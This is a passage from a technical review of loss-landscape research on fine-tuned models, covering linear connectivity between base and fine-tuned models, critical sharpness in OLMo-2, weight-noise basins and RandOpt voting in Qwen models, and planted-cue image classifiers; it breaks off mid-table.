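Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that the instruct and thinking models are linearly connected. It has three steps:

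1. Fine-tuned models stay in the basin of the base model they came from.
2. A basin is a connected region of low loss and roughly convex, so the straight line between two models in it has no barrier.
3. The instruct and thinking models come from the same base model, so they have no barrier between them.

The first step, which the paper presents as a theorem by Neyshabur and colleagues, is an interpretation of experiments that didn't use the base model as an endpoint. The barriers between copies of BERT show that the step isn't true in general.

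The second step assumes most of what the proof is meant to establish. A connected region need not contain the straight line between two of its points, so the proof also assumes that the basin is roughly convex, which already implies that such lines stay inside it. A shared starting point makes it more likely that the low-loss region around a particular base model is convex enough to contain both post-trained models, but this still has to be measured.

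Even if the argument worked, it would not rule out a barrier in the usual sense, where the loss along the path rises above a straight line drawn between the two endpoint losses. Yang and colleagues count a barrier only when the loss rises above the higher endpoint loss, so if the endpoint losses differ, a path can have no barrier by their definition and still rise well above that line.

Their measurements of the weights don't establish that the instruct and thinking models are linearly connected. They infer this from a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two models in every layer, but Wang's Llama-3.2-1B result shows that it doesn't follow. Every block in that model had a cosine similarity of at least 0.990 with its base counterpart, yet replacing the last block raised the loss by 2.76 nats. The doubts about where Wang's full path ends don't affect this result, because the test deliberately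 changed only one block.

Yang and colleagues also show that the mixtures' internal activity changes continuously with the mixing proportion, and prove that it must. But the proof applies to any two networks with the same architecture and bounded activity, whether or not they share a starting point. It establishes that a small enough change in the weights produces a small change in activity. The constant that links the two can be very large, so the activity can change continuously even if the mixtures pass through a region of high loss.

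Another theorem gives conditions under which accuracy never falls as the thinking model's share grows. One condition is that the thinking model is at least as likely as the instruct model to answer each question correctly. Another is that the mixtures' accuracy departs from a straight line only gradually. If both held, no mixture could be more accurate on average than the thinking model. In the researchers' results for Qwen3-4B, the 70% mixture scores 89.9% and the thinking model 88.2%. Unless that difference is due to chance, at least one of the conditions fails for these models.

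## Training on mathematics and other new domains: what moves a model out of the pretrained basin

Further training can take a model out of its pretrained basin, depending on the size of the training steps, the amount of new data, and how that data differs from the old. Fine-tuning on mathematics can run for thousands of steps without creating a clear loss barrier between the starting and fine-tuned weights, but training on the scale of pretraining has produced severe barriers. Researchers have also measured how large a single step can be before it damages what a model learned in pretraining.

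### How large a step the pretraining loss allows

Each training step changes the weights from θ to θ − ηu, where u is the direction of the update and η is the learning rate. A small step normally lowers the loss, and a step that is too large overshoots and raises it. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, define the critical learning rate η_c as the smallest η for which

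L(θ − ηu) > L(θ).

Critical sharpness is λ_c = 2/η_c, so a high value means that only small steps avoid raising the loss. The 2 comes from the same quadratic approximation that explains the gain from averaging weights. In that approximation, with gradient g, curvature matrix H and update direction u, the loss returns to its starting value at a step size of η_c ≈ 2gᵀu / uᵀHu. Critical sharpness is therefore approximately uᵀHu / gᵀu, the curvature along the update divided by the rate at which the loss initially falls.

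In the relative version, the update u comes from the new training data but is tested against the pretraining loss. The relative critical learning rate is the smallest step size along u that raises the pretraining loss, and relative critical sharpness is again 2 divided by that rate.

Kalra and colleagues find these limits with a line search, which only requires computing the loss at a few trial learning rates. They start from a guess and keep doubling or halving it until the limit lies between two successive values. They then test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the limit, and repeat until the ends differ by less than one part in 16.

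For example, suppose the loss on a batch of mathematics is 1.200 nats, and a step with learning rate x × 10⁻⁵ changes it to 1.200 − 0.005x + 0.001x². Starting from a guess of x = 3, the search goes as follows:

| x tried | Loss after the step | Where the limit must be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1940 | above 3 |
| 6 | 1.2060 | 3 to 6 |
| 4.5 | 1.1978 | 4.5 to 6 |
| 5.25 | 1.2013 | 4.5 to 5.25 |
| 4.875 | 1.1994 | 4.875 to 5.25 |
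| 5.0625 | 1.2003 | 4.875 to 5.0625 |

The midpoint of the last interval gives a critical learning rate of 4.97 × 10⁻⁵, close to the exact value of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and a critical sharpness of about 40,000.

Now suppose the same step changes the pretraining loss to 2.400 − 0.001x + 0.001x². This exceeds 2.400 once x is greater than 1, so the relative critical learning rate is 10⁻⁵ and the relative critical sharpness is 200,000. A step with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ lowers the mathematics loss to 1.194 but raises the pretraining loss to 2.406.

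In this example, the two losses have the same curvature, and the pretraining loss has the lower limit only because the update reduces it more slowly at first. High relative sharpness can therefore occur because the pretraining loss is steeply curved or because the update for the new task initially does little to reduce it. If the update raises the pretraining loss from the start, the relative critical learning rate is zero, whatever the curvature.

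### Mixing web text with mathematics in OLMo-2 7B

Kalra and colleagues applied the measure to OLMo-2 7B at the end of its main pretraining stage, which used 4 trillion tokens from the DCLM web collection. They computed updates from mixtures of DCLM and mathematics text and checked how large a step each mixture allowed before the loss rose on DCLM or on several other tasks.

When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times as high for DCLM as for the other tasks, so the pretraining loss limited the step size. Adding DCLM to the mixture allowed larger steps. When the mixture was almost all DCLM, the most sensitive tasks were mathematics and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The largest step that raised the loss on none of the tasks was possible at a DCLM share of about 0.7, where the sharpness curves crossed.

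The researchers then trained the model for 16,000 steps, or about a billion tokens, with different DCLM shares and constant learning rates. They measured accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K. They chose GSM8K because it can improve quickly. During OLMo-2's original final stage, GSM8K accuracy jumped from 25% to 58% at a single checkpoint.

GSM8K accuracy was generally highest with little DCLM and a high learning rate, above the limit for the pretraining loss. MMLU accuracy was best preserved below that limit. A DCLM share of about 0.6 with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ was a good compromise, close to the share of 0.7 that the sharpness curves had suggested before any training. For the full mixture used in OLMo-2's final stage, the same analysis suggests a share of 0.6, whereas the developers used 0.47. Kalra and colleagues did not test this prediction by training.

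The limit applies to one step from the starting weights, but the runs took 16,000 steps. In the numerical example, a learning rate of 0.2 × 10⁻⁵ is well below the limit of 10⁻⁵, yet ten steps at that rate in the same direction would move the weights as far as one step at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and raise the pretraining loss to 2.402. A low learning rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a long run preserves the pretraining loss. Mixing in pretraining data helps because later updates can then correct a rise in that loss.

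### Higher pretraining loss without a barrier

Kalra and colleagues use "pretraining basin" for a region where the pretraining loss remains low, and treat a rise in that loss as the sign that a model has left it. This criterion limits the loss only locally, and they did not interpolate between the original and trained models, so their results don't show whether a barrier separates the two.

A model can leave the basin in their sense without a barrier. If the loss curves upwards along the path from the pretrained to the fine-tuned weights, it stays below the straight line joining its endpoint values, however far it rises. The pretraining loss in the numerical example curves upwards in this way.

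The opposite can happen when training follows a curved valley. Suppose the pretraining loss stays at 2.40 throughout a run, but the valley bends around a hill where the loss peaks at 2.90. No step raises the pretraining loss, so the model never leaves the basin in Kalra and colleagues' sense. But if the straight line from the first weights to the last crosses the peak of the hill, it has a barrier of 0.50 nats.

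The models with the best GSM8K accuracy may therefore still be linearly connected to OLMo-2. But large gains in mathematics went with a loss of general ability in the experiment, which is a reason to test these models for a barrier.

### Large steps cause more drift for the same progress

The learning rate affects forgetting even among models that have learned the new data equally well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four base models with about a billion weights each on conversations between people and an assistant. At the same training loss, the models fine-tuned with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal activity had rotated further from the base model's.

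To find out why, the researchers interpolated between the weights before and after individual training steps in one of the models, OLMo-1B. The model's internal activity changed roughly in proportion to the length of the step, but the loss curved upward, so doubling the step less than doubled the improvement. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 0.010 and causes one unit of drift in the internal activity, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 0.016 and causes two units. Lowering the loss by 0.080 then takes either eight short steps, which cause eight units of drift, or five long steps, which cause ten units.

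The pretraining learning rate matters too, but in the opposite direction. Rofin and colleagues studied SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate was held constant until near the end of pretraining and then lowered. As the rate fell, the model's predictions became much more sensitive to random changes in the weights, and fine-tuned copies began to forget more. Kalra and colleagues similarly found that critical sharpness kept rising in OLMo-2 7B as its learning rate fell. Rising sharpness might help explain why Kwok and colleagues found higher barriers between fine-tuned copies of later OLMo-1B checkpoints. But Rofin and colleagues did not measure barriers, and they acknowledge that their evidence linking the falling learning rate to sharpness is correlational.

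### RoBERTa after up to four new domains

In an earlier study, *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) measured connectivity directly in a much smaller model, RoBERTa. They continued its pretraining on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, then computer science papers, and finally news articles. They trained on each domain for 12,500 steps, with 2,048 text sequences per step, and saved the model at the end of each domain.

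The researchers wanted to know whether a developer who has fine-tuned an old version of a model can reuse that work when a new version comes out. They fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and each updated version on CHEMPROT, a task about relations between chemicals and proteins in biomedical text. They interpolated between the fine-tuned original and each fine-tuned update, and measured performance on CHEMPROT at 25 points along each path.

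Performance dipped slightly near the midpoint for all four updated versions. The dip after biomedical training was about the same whether that training had lasted 2,500 steps or 12,500. For comparison, the researchers pretrained another RoBERTa from random weights. Performance dropped sharply between its fine-tuned version and the original's, so the near-flat paths depended on shared pretraining.

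Adding domains did not steadily weaken the connection. The dip was larger for the version trained on two domains, ending with reviews, than for the one trained on all four, ending with news. Qin and colleagues conclude that the kind of data matters more than the length of training, and note that news is the domain most like RoBERTa's original pretraining data. They tested only one order of domains, so the result could also depend on that order.

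This is not a direct test of the path from the original weights, because both endpoints had been fine-tuned on CHEMPROT. But fine-tuning moved the weights far less than 2,500 steps of continued pretraining did, so most of the distance between the endpoints probably came from the new domains. A bigger limitation is that CHEMPROT scores are weak evidence of the loss on RoBERTa's original pretraining text.

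The researchers also added the original model's CHEMPROT weight delta to the updated versions without further training. The delta became less useful soon after biomedical training began, but the score then levelled off well above that of an updated model without the delta. Selected attention heads in the first two updated versions also responded to the same input much as they did in the original model. Continued pretraining had evidently kept parts of the model compatible with the old fine-tuning, though a few attention patterns can't show that the whole computation stayed the same.

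### Long fine-tuning and pretraining-scale training

In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tested whether long fine-tuning eventually creates a barrier in a larger model. They fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct on 99,000 mathematics examples, with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and saved 15 checkpoints between steps 50 and 20,000. By the last checkpoint, the model had seen each example about three times. They interpolated from the starting model to each checkpoint and found no pronounced barrier in GSM8K accuracy.

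Fine-tuning here started from an instruct model, and GSM8K is similar to the fine-tuning data, some of which was derived from it. The result shows that mathematical ability can stay intact along the linear path between the two models after a long fine-tuning run, but it provides little evidence about the pretraining loss.

Baumann and colleagues found severe barriers in performance between Qwen2.5 base models and their Qwen2.5-Coder descendants. This supports the view that Coder left the basin. Wang's tests of Coder and Math showed large rises in loss but could not establish that Coder had left. The number of training steps alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with SmolLM2, because the two kinds of training also differ in data, learning rate and starting model.

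Restricting how the weights can change may also limit the barriers. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen 3.5 models separately on five domains, including mathematics and code. They used low-rank adapters, which confine the change to each weight matrix to a small number of directions. They trained each copy for up to five times as long as it took to reach its best validation loss. The average barrier between pairs of copies grew throughout but stayed below 0.35.

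Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the adapters kept the copies in the pretrained basin. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not compare the adapter-trained copies with fully fine-tuned ones or interpolate to the base model. They also calculated the barrier by subtracting the plain mean of the endpoint losses, which can inflate it. A barrier of 0.35 nats would not be negligible, since it lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 30%. A simple average of the five copies lost between 14 and 23 percentage points of accuracy when training ran for five times the optimal length, though overfitting in the individual copies may account for part of this.

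### Learning more and staying close

The training that teaches a model most about a new domain may also be the most likely to move it out of the basin. In the OLMo-2 experiment, the settings that worked best for GSM8K raised the pretraining loss above the limit. Released models show a similar but looser pattern. Wang found that the instruct models farthest from their base models tended to gain most on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.82 across eight pairs. The two Llama-3.2 models and Gemma-2-2B gained 5 to 9 points, while the pairs with the smallest changes gained almost nothing or lost a little. Because there were only eight pairs and their training methods differed, this doesn't show that larger changes cause larger gains.

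Leaving the basin doesn't guarantee better learning. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues used high learning rates to push image classifiers out of the pretrained basin, accuracy on the new task fell. Large learning rates also matter in Lubana and colleagues' planted-cue experiments on image classifiers.

Undoing part of each weight change can sometimes help a model learn more overall. Baumann and colleagues trained GPT-2 on ten domains of text, with up to 512 batches from one domain at a time. After each stretch, they moved the weights part of the way back to their values at its start. Keeping 60% of the change improved predictions across the ten domains by an average of 0.463 bits per token, compared with 0.386 for keeping all of it. Cutting the learning rate to 60% instead gave 0.412, so the benefit didn't come just from taking smaller steps.

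In experiments on reasoning puzzles, moving the weights back toward their pretrained values recovered much of the performance that supervised fine-tuning had lost on other tasks. It recovered little after reinforcement learning, which fits other evidence that models forget less when they train on their own answers. The amount of training alone therefore doesn't predict how much a model will lose.

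Most of the flat paths between base and fine-tuned language models come from post-training that changed the weights only slightly. For that kind of training, they support the argument's first premise, that fine-tuned models stay in their base model's basin. A flat path to a lightly tuned chat model is poor evidence about a model that continued pretraining on a large mathematics corpus, even if both started from the same base.

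## Random changes to Qwen and Llama weights: how wide the basin is and how much variety it holds

Interpolation tests only the straight line between two models. Researchers explore the weights around a single model by adding random noise to them and testing the result. Two studies that did this with Qwen and Llama models seem to disagree. One found that scores hardly change close to the trained weights, while the other found many nearby models that do better on one task and worse on others.

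### Flat scores, then a collapse

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. They used instruct versions of all three because base models cannot hold the conversations the tests require. For every weight, they drew a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These numbers form a random direction δ. They then changed the original weights θ to θ + αδ and tested the model at increasing values of α. At α = 0.003, a typical weight changes by about 0.003.

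They used MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of HumanEval problems solved fell as follows:

| Noise scale α | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0.00 |

Chen and colleagues call the flat part a basin, meaning a region where random noise in the weights barely changes a benchmark score. This is close to the flatness condition in Neyshabur and colleagues' (ε, δ)-basin, but it doesn't cover the path between two trained models. Chen and colleagues describe scores inside the basin as literally unchanged. This is true of GSM8K and MMLU up to a noise scale of 0.0015, but the coding score declines gradually before its steep fall.

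The flat region grows with model size. Of six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion weights) has no clear flat region, while the region around the 32-billion-weight model is nearly twice as wide as the one around Qwen2.5-7B.

One random direction could be unusual, so the researchers also ran a statistical test with 100,000 random samples. They conclude with 99% confidence that, at a noise scale of 0.01, more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's AdvBench score at its best value. That result is hard to reconcile with the coding scores, which fall to zero at a noise scale of 0.006. The paper also gives the noise scale for its safety guarantee as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. Because of these discrepancies, the finding that the basin is flat is more trustworthy than its reported radius.

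Comparing radii between model families is also risky. Yoshihara and Hamade (2026) point out in *Modular Norm RandOpt* that noise of the same size can have very different effects in different parts of a network. Wang's rescaled normalisation weights showed the same problem for distances between models.

### The loss rises where the score stays flat

The basin has a flat floor when each answer is scored as either right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used a likelihood-based benchmark instead, the surface around Qwen2.5-7B was smooth.

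Noise can raise a model's loss without changing its score. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and noise lowers the model's log-odds for the right one from 4 to 2 and then to 0.5. The loss rises from 0.02 to 0.13 and then to 0.47 nats, but the right answer is still the more probable one, so the score on that question doesn't change. If the log-odds fall to −0.5, the loss is 0.97 nats and the score drops to zero.

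Chen and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. Its loss on web text rose gradually, from 3.05 nats without noise to 3.07, 3.13, 3.29 and 3.68 at noise scales of 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. Doubling the noise from 0.005 to 0.010 quadrupled the increase in loss, from 0.02 to 0.08 nats, as the quadratic approximation predicts. Beyond that, the loss rose faster than the approximation predicts.

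The researchers argue that the flat scores reflect more than a threshold. They gave a harmful request to noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B and always took the most probable next token, so only the noise could change the output. All the copies refused, but in different words. This shows that refusing is robust, but also that a constant score can hide changes in what the model writes. A flat score is therefore weak evidence that the computation stayed the same.

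### Random, fine-tuning and worst-case directions

Random noise barely tests the direction in which fine-tuning moves a model. In a space of d dimensions, noise with scale σ has a length of about σ√d, but it moves the weights only about σ along any direction chosen beforehand. For a model with 7 billion weights and σ = 0.003, the noise has a length of about 251 and moves the weights about 0.003 along the fine-tuning direction. Chen and colleagues put the distance between the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B at 26, so noise about ten times that length moves the weights almost none of the way from one to the other. The evidence for low loss between these two models comes from Wang's interpolation.

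Chen and colleagues also tested some fine-tuning directions, scaled to the same length as the random noise. Along the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version, the scores behaved much as they did under random noise. The direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, had a narrower flat region. In the worst-case direction, which they found by searching for the greatest damage, every score collapsed after a very small movement, so a basin that is wide in most directions can still be very narrow in a few.

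The paper lists the fine-tuned models it measured as lying within the basin because the distances are shorter than the basin's radius. But one listed distance, 359 between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek's reasoning model, exceeds the paper's radius of 251, and this is the pair whose half-and-half mixture did badly on AIME 2024. Even for the shorter distances, a radius measured with random noise can't establish that moving in a particular direction is safe.

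At equal distances from the pretrained weights, the researchers' GPT-2 results contradict their suggestion that ordinary fine-tuning, being meant to improve the model, can do no more harm than random noise. Fine-tuning on mathematics text raised the loss on web text from 3.05 to 3.39 nats at a distance of 0.00005√d, going by the units in the researchers' table. Random noise needed more than 300 times that distance to raise the loss as much.

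Noise tolerance may still help predict which models forget less. A second GPT-2, trained with noise added to its weights, had a loss of 3.52 at a noise scale of 0.035, compared with 7.41 for the ordinary GPT-2. After the longest fine-tuning on mathematics, the noise-trained model's loss on web text was 4.57, compared with 7.64 for the ordinary model.

### Solution density and spectral discordance

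Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, used the same kind of noise to look for improvements. They define solution density as the probability that a random change raises a model's score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Each weight receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, which was 0.005 in these measurements. If 100 of 500 noisy copies beat the original by at least two percentage points, δ(0.02) is 0.2.

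In instruct versions of Qwen2.5, density rose with model size. On GSM8K, the share of 500 noisy copies that matched or beat the original was 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights and 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

If noise had no systematic effect, about half the copies would still match or beat the original by luck, and ties would add a few more, so a share of 64% does not mean that 64% of random changes improved the model. Much of the rise could come from noise no longer harming larger models, as Chen and colleagues found. Gan and Isola also report that the density of copies that beat the original by a margin of 5% rises with model size, which is harder to explain by luck.

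Their second measure, spectral discordance, asks whether the same random changes do well on every task. They rank all the noisy copies on each of M tasks and compute the correlation C_jk between the rankings for each pair of tasks. Spectral discordance is one minus the average correlation:

D = 1 − [1 / (M(M − 1))] Σ_{j≠k} C_jk.

If the rankings for three tasks have pairwise correlations of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is 0.2 and D is 0.8. D is 0 when all the rankings agree and 1 when they are unrelated. Its maximum for M tasks is M/(M − 1), or about 1.17 for the seven tasks in the study.

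D rose steadily with the size of the Qwen2.5 model. Gan and Isola conclude that large models are surrounded by specialists, which improve on one task while getting worse on others. They call such a neighbourhood a thicket.

Two features of the measure weaken this conclusion. A D of 1 means that success on one task is unrelated to success on another, whereas a systematic trade-off would push D above 1. Ranking the noisy copies also discards the size of the differences between them. If every copy had the same true ability, chance would decide the rankings and D would be close to 1. An increase in D with model size could therefore come partly from larger models changing less under noise.

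Tests on separate questions show that some of the differences between altered copies are real. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, ranked 200 altered copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B by their GSM8K scores on one set of questions. Scores on two other sets of questions rose with rank over the lower three quarters of the ranking. In the top quarter, they stayed flat while scores on the original set rose another eight points, so the ranking could be used to tell worse copies from better ones but not to pick out the best.

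### Guess, select and vote

Gan and Isola turned their finding into a method called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, each with different random noise at a scale of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every copy on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. For each new question, let all 50 answer and take the most common answer.

They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, using the same amount of computation for training. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in per cent:

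| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| MATH-500 | 58.6 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 68.7 |
| OlympiadBench (competition mathematics) | 24.5 | 34.4 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 69.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.9 |
| ROCStories (reordering sentences) | 54.7 | 49.0 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 42.3 |

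RandOpt had the advantage of 50 answers per question, while PPO and GRPO gave one. In a test on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, voting raised PPO and GRPO to about 79%, closer to RandOpt's 85%. The comparison also provides little evidence about base models, since only one of its six models, OLMo-3-7B, is a base model. RandOpt did raise that model's MATH-500 score from 31.3% to 59.3%.

Voting accounts for much of the gain. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 43.2% on MATH-500 before any change. Cendra and colleagues note that in Gan and Isola's results, the best single copy scored 48.5% and a vote of 50 copies scored 59.7%. When Cendra and colleagues reran the experiment with 1,000 copies, the best copy scored 39.8% on MATH-500, slightly below the original model's 41.0%. On GSM8K, the best copy scored 66.1%, compared with 61.5% for the original.

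Yoshihara and Hamade reached a similar conclusion by adjusting the noise for each part of the network. On GSM8K, their version needed at most one-twelfth as many copies as RandOpt to do as well. High-scoring copies were more common, but that explains only a 1.2- to 1.8-fold reduction. Most of the improvement came from a better distribution of right answers among the copies that voted.

Answer formatting explains another part of the gain. Gan and Isola broke down RandOpt's 86.7% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Of that total, 19.0 percentage points came from questions where the original model had found the right number but had not presented it as the answer checker required, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. About three fifths of the newly accepted answers therefore only corrected the format. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under this strict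 check, well below the 79.8% in the main comparison, so the split may not apply to the gains there.

The 12.3 points that Gan and Isola attribute to reasoning may not reflect new reasoning either, because a vote can correct a mistake that the original model makes only sometimes.

### The same gains with frozen weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested whether the method needs changes to the weights at all. They left the weights unchanged and altered only the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Each voter adds its own fixed set of random numbers to the logits, which makes some tokens slightly more likely and others less likely. The rest of the method is the same.

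For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, they compared this with RandOpt, with a soup of altered models, and with ordinary voting among random samples from the original model. The scores are in per cent:

| Task | Original | Soup | RandOpt | Random logit changes | Ordinary voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 62.0 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
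| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 36.5 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP | 64.3 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| ROCStories | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
| USPTO | 28.6 | 31.9 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

A method that kept the weights frozen achieved nearly all of RandOpt's gains. With the same number of candidates, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

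Ordinary voting also scored far higher here than in Gan and Isola's comparison, where it reached 66.8% on Countdown with the same model. Much of RandOpt's apparent advantage over voting may therefore come from a weak baseline. On weaker models, ordinary voting scored well below RandOpt, so selecting good voters matters for those models.

The soup's scores fit this explanation. Averaging 50 independent noise vectors gives a vector about a seventh as long as each one, so the soup lies close to the original weights. Its scores also stay close to the original model's, because averaging removes the differences that made the vote useful.

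### How flat scores and varied models fit together

The two original studies agree that small models tolerate little noise and large ones tolerate more. Gan and Isola measured density at a noise scale of 0.005. In Chen and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B had lost about half its coding score at that scale. None of the noisy copies of the smallest model matched the original on GSM8K, as we would expect if 0.005 is outside its flat region. The much wider flat region around the 32-billion-weight model could explain why most of its copies did at least as well as the original.

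RandOpt itself uses less noise, from 0.001 to 0.003, a range in which Chen and colleagues saw small changes in Qwen2.5-7B. In this range, the studies differ mainly in what they measure. Chen and colleagues follow the score along a typical direction, while Gan and Isola pick the best of thousands of noisy copies. If noisy copies average 60% with a standard deviation of two points, a typical copy looks unchanged, but the best of 500 will probably score about 66%.

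Copies with the same score can also make different mistakes, so a flat average score can hide a lot of variety. Suppose three models each answer 60% of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. Real copies share many mistakes, but voting can still correct some of the ones they don't share.

A nearby model can behave very differently from the original, but random guessing seldom finds one. Cendra and colleagues used a guided search instead and found a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that scored 34.5% on new Countdown problems, compared with 15.5% for the original. They never found this region of weights again in later runs.

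Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, suggest that random changes help when they happen to push a model towards something it can already do. They trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's activations for every input. On average over 17 tasks and 18 models, this worked as well as fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. They also found connected regions of vectors that produce the same behaviour, but these regions are in activation space, so they are not evidence about basins in weight space.

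Gröger and colleagues repeated the random search in weight space with 300 noisy copies of each model. On GSM8K, an average of only one in five of the top 20 copies still beat the original on new questions, and for six of the 18 models, none did. In a separate test on behaviours such as answering in a given language, the search succeeded more often when the corresponding region in activation space was wide. This correlation supports their explanation but can't prove it.

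A change in task scores doesn't show that a model has acquired a new mechanism. Random changes to the logits can raise MATH-500 accuracy by 18 points without changing any weights. The model picks different tokens and so follows different lines of reasoning.

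## Image classifiers with a planted cue: whether a barrier-free path means the same mechanism

A fine-tuned model may compute differently from its base model even if it stays in the same basin. Ruling this out requires assuming that models in one basin compute in the same way. Lubana and colleagues studied the link between barriers and mechanisms in image classifiers, where they could plant an artificial cue and check whether a classifier relied on it. They found that classifiers with a barrier between them relied on different features. The assumption instead requires that classifiers without a barrier rely on the same features, which can fail even in a model with only two weights.

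### Mechanistic similarity as shared invariances

Lubana and colleagues describe an image by a list of independent attributes, such as the shape of the object and the background. An intervention changes only one attribute. A model is invariant to an intervention if the change doesn't raise its loss. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by their shape is invariant to changes of background, while one that relies on grass is not. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions.

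The researchers argue that testing one attribute at a time is enough, because a model invariant to each of two interventions must be invariant to both together. This holds only if the invariance extends to images that already have another attribute altered. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote among three cues that always agree in the training data. It still classifies an image correctly after any one cue changes, but can be wrong after two change.

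The definition covers only a model's inputs and outputs, so two models can have the same invariances but different circuits (the sets of internal components that produce the answer).

### Fine-tuning on images without the cue

In the main dataset, the cue was a 3 × 3 pixel box added to CIFAR-10 photographs, which show ten kinds of object. The box's position indicated the right category. Boxes are easier to learn than objects, so classifiers trained on these images came to rely on the boxes. The researchers also used CIFAR-100 photographs with coloured boxes, and a dataset called Dominoes, which joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing whose category indicates the photograph's category.

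They tested the classifiers on four versions of the images: without the cue, with the right cue, with a randomised cue, and with the right cue on a randomly chosen photograph. On the last version, a classifier that ignores the cue should score about 10% on CIFAR-10, and one that relies entirely on the cue should score close to 100%.

Classifiers trained from scratch with and without the cue had a barrier on the straight line between them, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match. A simple curve could still join them with no loss of accuracy on the images used to find it.

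For the fine-tuning test, the researchers trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on images, some or all of which had the cue. They then fine-tuned the networks on images without the cue, using several learning rates, and interpolated between the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Both endpoints had the same ten output categories, so the base model could be an endpoint. Neyshabur and colleagues never used the base model as an endpoint in their barrier tests.

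At small and medium learning rates, there was no barrier on images with the cue, and the fine-tuned classifiers responded to altered images much as the base model did. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned classifiers ignored the cue. When every pretraining image had the cue, there was a barrier even at small learning rates. That base model had never learned to recognise the objects, so it had to learn a new way of classifying images during fine-tuning.

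These results are consistent with a close link between barriers and mechanisms, but a large learning rate might cause both the barrier and the new behaviour. The researchers therefore also trained models specifically to have a barrier.

### Training a model to have a barrier

Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), uses a small set of clean images, meaning images without the cue, and the original training images with it. Let θ be the weights being trained and θ_C the fixed weights of the base model. The method minimises the sum of three terms:

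1. The classification loss on the clean images.
2. A barrier term, the average over t of |1 − L_cue((1 − t)θ + tθ_C)|, where L_cue is the loss on images with the cue. Values of t come from a bell curve centred on 0.5 and restricted to between 0 and 1. This term pushes the loss of the mixtures towards 1.
3. An invariance term. For each category, the method averages the activity in the layer before the output, once over images with the cue and once over clean images. The term is the squared distance between these two averages, averaged over the categories.

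The barrier term moves the model away from its old mechanism but doesn't determine which mechanism replaces it. The invariance term favours one that treats images with and without the cue alike.

For the comparison, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on 47,500 images and fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean ones. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the pretraining images had the cue, averaged over three runs:

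| Fine-tuning method | No cue | Right cue | Randomised cue | Right cue, random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
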